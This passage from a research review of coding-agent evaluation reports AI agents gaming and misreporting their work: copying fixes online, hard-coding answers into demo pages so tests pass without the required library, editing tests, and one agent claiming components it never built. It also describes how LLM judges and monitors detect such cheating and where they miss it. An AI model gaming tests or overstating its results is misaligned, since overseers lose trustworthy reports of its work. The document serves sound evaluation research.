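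In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how much copying contributes to scores. They ran three open models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, three times per task. They had removed later fixes from the local history, but in some runs the agents could use the internet. A panel of three language models read the full record of each run. The bracketed figures in the table are the share of all runs that passed with the help of a shortcut the panel detected.

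| Agent's model | Passed with internet access | Passed without it | Passed with access, but told to work independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% (35.7%) | 71.2% (15.2%) | 73.4% (2.9%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% (63.9%) | 75.1% (18.6%) | 75.3% (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% (72.1%) | 76.9% (26.3%) | 76.9% (5.7%) |

Telling the agents to work independently reduced copying much more than it reduced pass rates, which fell by only 7 to 13 points. The agents could therefore have solved most of the copied tasks themselves, so copying inflated their scores less than the figures in brackets suggest. Only the run's record shows which passes were copies. But the panel isn't fully reliable. It consisted of the same three models as the agents, and on a sample of Qwen's runs it agreed with human reviewers about successful shortcuts 82.3% of the time.

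Researchers also disagree about what counts as copying. Ludwig and colleagues include fixes that a model reconstructs from memory, and cutting off the internet can't prevent those. Gui treats recall as honest work because the model had that knowledge before the task began. *FrogNano* describes reading the project's earlier history as ordinary debugging, even when the old code resembles the fix.

One remedy is to delete the history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) replaces it with a single version containing the bug. This removes the leak, but it also removes older versions that an honest agent might have used, and it can't remove answers available elsewhere. In one data-matching task that Zheng and colleagues studied, one agent worked from the supplied data and another downloaded the published answers, and both got full marks.

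### A library that nothing uses

A customer may also care how the code is organised. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to write a library, a collection of code for other programs to use. The agents had to take an interactive data table from React, a web toolkit, and reproduce it in Angular, another web toolkit. The instructions required reusable building blocks and ruled out a single demonstration program.

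To check the result, 222 tests simulated clicks and typing in a browser. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs the agents had no access to these tests. In the other 12 they could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Ma and colleagues then checked whether four parts of the table (selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation) really ran from the library.

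| Agent's model | Access to the tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with an unused or missing library part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 222 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 161 to 222 | 5 of 6 |

GPT-5.5's score of 161 comes from a run in which it had access to the tests but never used them. The other 11 runs with access all passed 221 or 222, but in seven of them at least one part worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demo page. In one run, GPT-5.5 delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, but its final message listed standalone components among the finished work.

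Testing more inputs would not have revealed this. The demo page sorts and selects correctly, so it would pass a million random clicks and satisfy any relation between one click and the next. The missing requirement is about where the code is. Similarly, a web page containing program A gives the correct answer for every year, even if the calendar library behind it is broken.

Mutation testing can reveal part of the problem. Ma and colleagues disabled each of the 12 library parts that existed but were unused, and no test result changed. When they disabled three parts that the demo pages did use, between 7 and 15 tests failed. A disabled part is a large mutant, and if it survives, the tests did not depend on that part. This is a good reason to mutate the agent's own code, despite the danger of relying on the resulting score. However, mutation testing can't detect that a library is missing, because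 there is no library code to mutate.

Testers could also run the library from a page that the agent didn't write. Ma and colleagues did this for the six runs without access to the tests, where the agents had delivered no demo page. They had to write a separate set of pages for each library, ranging from 1,240 to 3,392 lines of code, because every agent had designed its library differently. If the instructions had specified exactly how other programs call the library, one set might have been enough.

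Reading the code usually takes less work. A short script can check whether the demo page calls the library, which is how Ma and colleagues classified the runs with access. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) applies the same approach to projects' contribution rules. It checks the saved code from 8,000 agent runs against those rules, separately from the tests.

The agents gamed the tests, since they passed without delivering what the instructions required. Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were sound and a proper library would have passed them. The study covers only one task and two models that newer ones have overtaken, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. Hiding the tests isn't an obvious solution, because the agents without access to them wrote real libraries that failed 33 to 74 of the tests.

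### How well language models judge the work

People don't have time to read every change and record, so evaluators often use language models as judges. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld compared such judges with held-out tests in EvilGenie, which has 154 hard programming-contest problems. They ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder containing the visible tests and the script that ran them, and could edit both. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. The judges read each problem and the agent's final program, and people reviewed the programs that a judge or another check had flagged.

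Cheating was rare on the 145 clearly stated problems, where Codex hard-coded answers once, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI never. On the nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, Codex did so four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

On the clear problems, the GPT-5 judge missed no cheating and raised one false alarm. Held-out tests were less precise. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven of these were cheats, and three were rough shortcuts, such as solving small cases properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more of Claude Code's shortcuts passed the held-out tests as well. Three of its hard-coded programs failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out results would not have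 flagged them.

These results favour the judge but rest on very few cases. The judges' results cover only Codex and Claude Code, which together produced four hard-coded programs on the clear problems. A judge that misses half of such programs would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. The researchers also didn't review every program that passed unflagged. Contest programs are short, and Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld expect judges to do worse on larger projects.

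*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents a harder test for judges, a dataset called TRACE. It contains 517 invented records of coding sessions, averaging 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, with instructions to make the cheating subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it compared several.

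Deshpande and colleagues sometimes describe the score as the share of cheating detected, but they define it as a macro F1 score, which averages performance on the cheating and honest sessions. On the full dataset, which has 249 honest sessions, random guessing would score about 50% and never flagging anything would score about 33%, so a score of 45% is worse than guessing. Some judges flagged too few sessions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, flagged no honest sessions but missed a lot of cheating.

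The judges were better at identifying altered tests and special-casing than abuses that depend on the purpose of the task. They often excused cheating if the user in the session had accepted the work or the agent had been open about it. They also tended to treat badly built solutions as poor engineering rather than cheating. That would be a fair verdict on program D, but judges can't replace held-out tests for subtle overfitting, because a held-out test can catch an honest mistake that a judge looking for cheating has no reason to flag. The low scores may also partly reflect disagreement over what counts as cheating, since TRACE includes excessive comments and blank lines.

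More recent results are better. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly cheap models as judges on 5,021 examples from six datasets, including TRACE, and the best were right more than 93% of the time. But on TRACE and another dataset of sessions with many tool calls, four of the stronger judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of cheating they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues left out the longest transcripts, so the results may not apply to agents that work for many hours.

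A judge also needs the right evidence. Zheng and colleagues gave a judge the task, the result and the agent's own record, and it was right in only 36% of cases. Their system also records what reached the grader and where the score came from. It left 18 of the 144 cases undecided and was right in 96% of the rest. They had chosen cases that couldn't be decided from the task files alone, so a judge would probably do better on ordinary cases.

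Reading the code can reveal special-casing that has no effect on the program's behaviour. Suppose an agent writes program A and adds a line that returns yes for 2024 before the rule runs. The new program gives the same answer as A for every year, so no test can distinguish them. Jiang and colleagues found 150 shortcuts that passed all the hidden tests, and nearly all of them combined stored answers with code that also solved the hidden cases. This kind of special-casing is harmless, but it may show that the agent was working from the tests.

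### Requirements nobody wrote down

Even a careful reader can only compare the work with requirements they know about. Some requirements are in the tests but not in the instructions, like the numeric password in the Django task. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults in the benchmark's tasks. They corrected 55 tasks, 25 of them because a hidden test checked something the instructions didn't mention. For each correction, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the new instructions. The correction was accepted only if that program passed the hidden tests.

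That approach works because the tests contain the missing requirement. When a requirement is in neither the tests nor the instructions, somebody has to notice it by using the program or reading the code. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists problems that a passing patch can still have, such as duplicated logic, fragile assumptions and heavier use of memory or processing time. Once a reviewer notices that the leap-year function stores users' dates, a tester can write a test that fails if the function saves anything.

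People can't review everything, so they usually start with what the automatic checks flag. EvilGenie reviewed 27 of the 462 programs. But automatic checks don't cover a requirement nobody has thought of, so reviewers also need to read some of the work the checks didn't flag.
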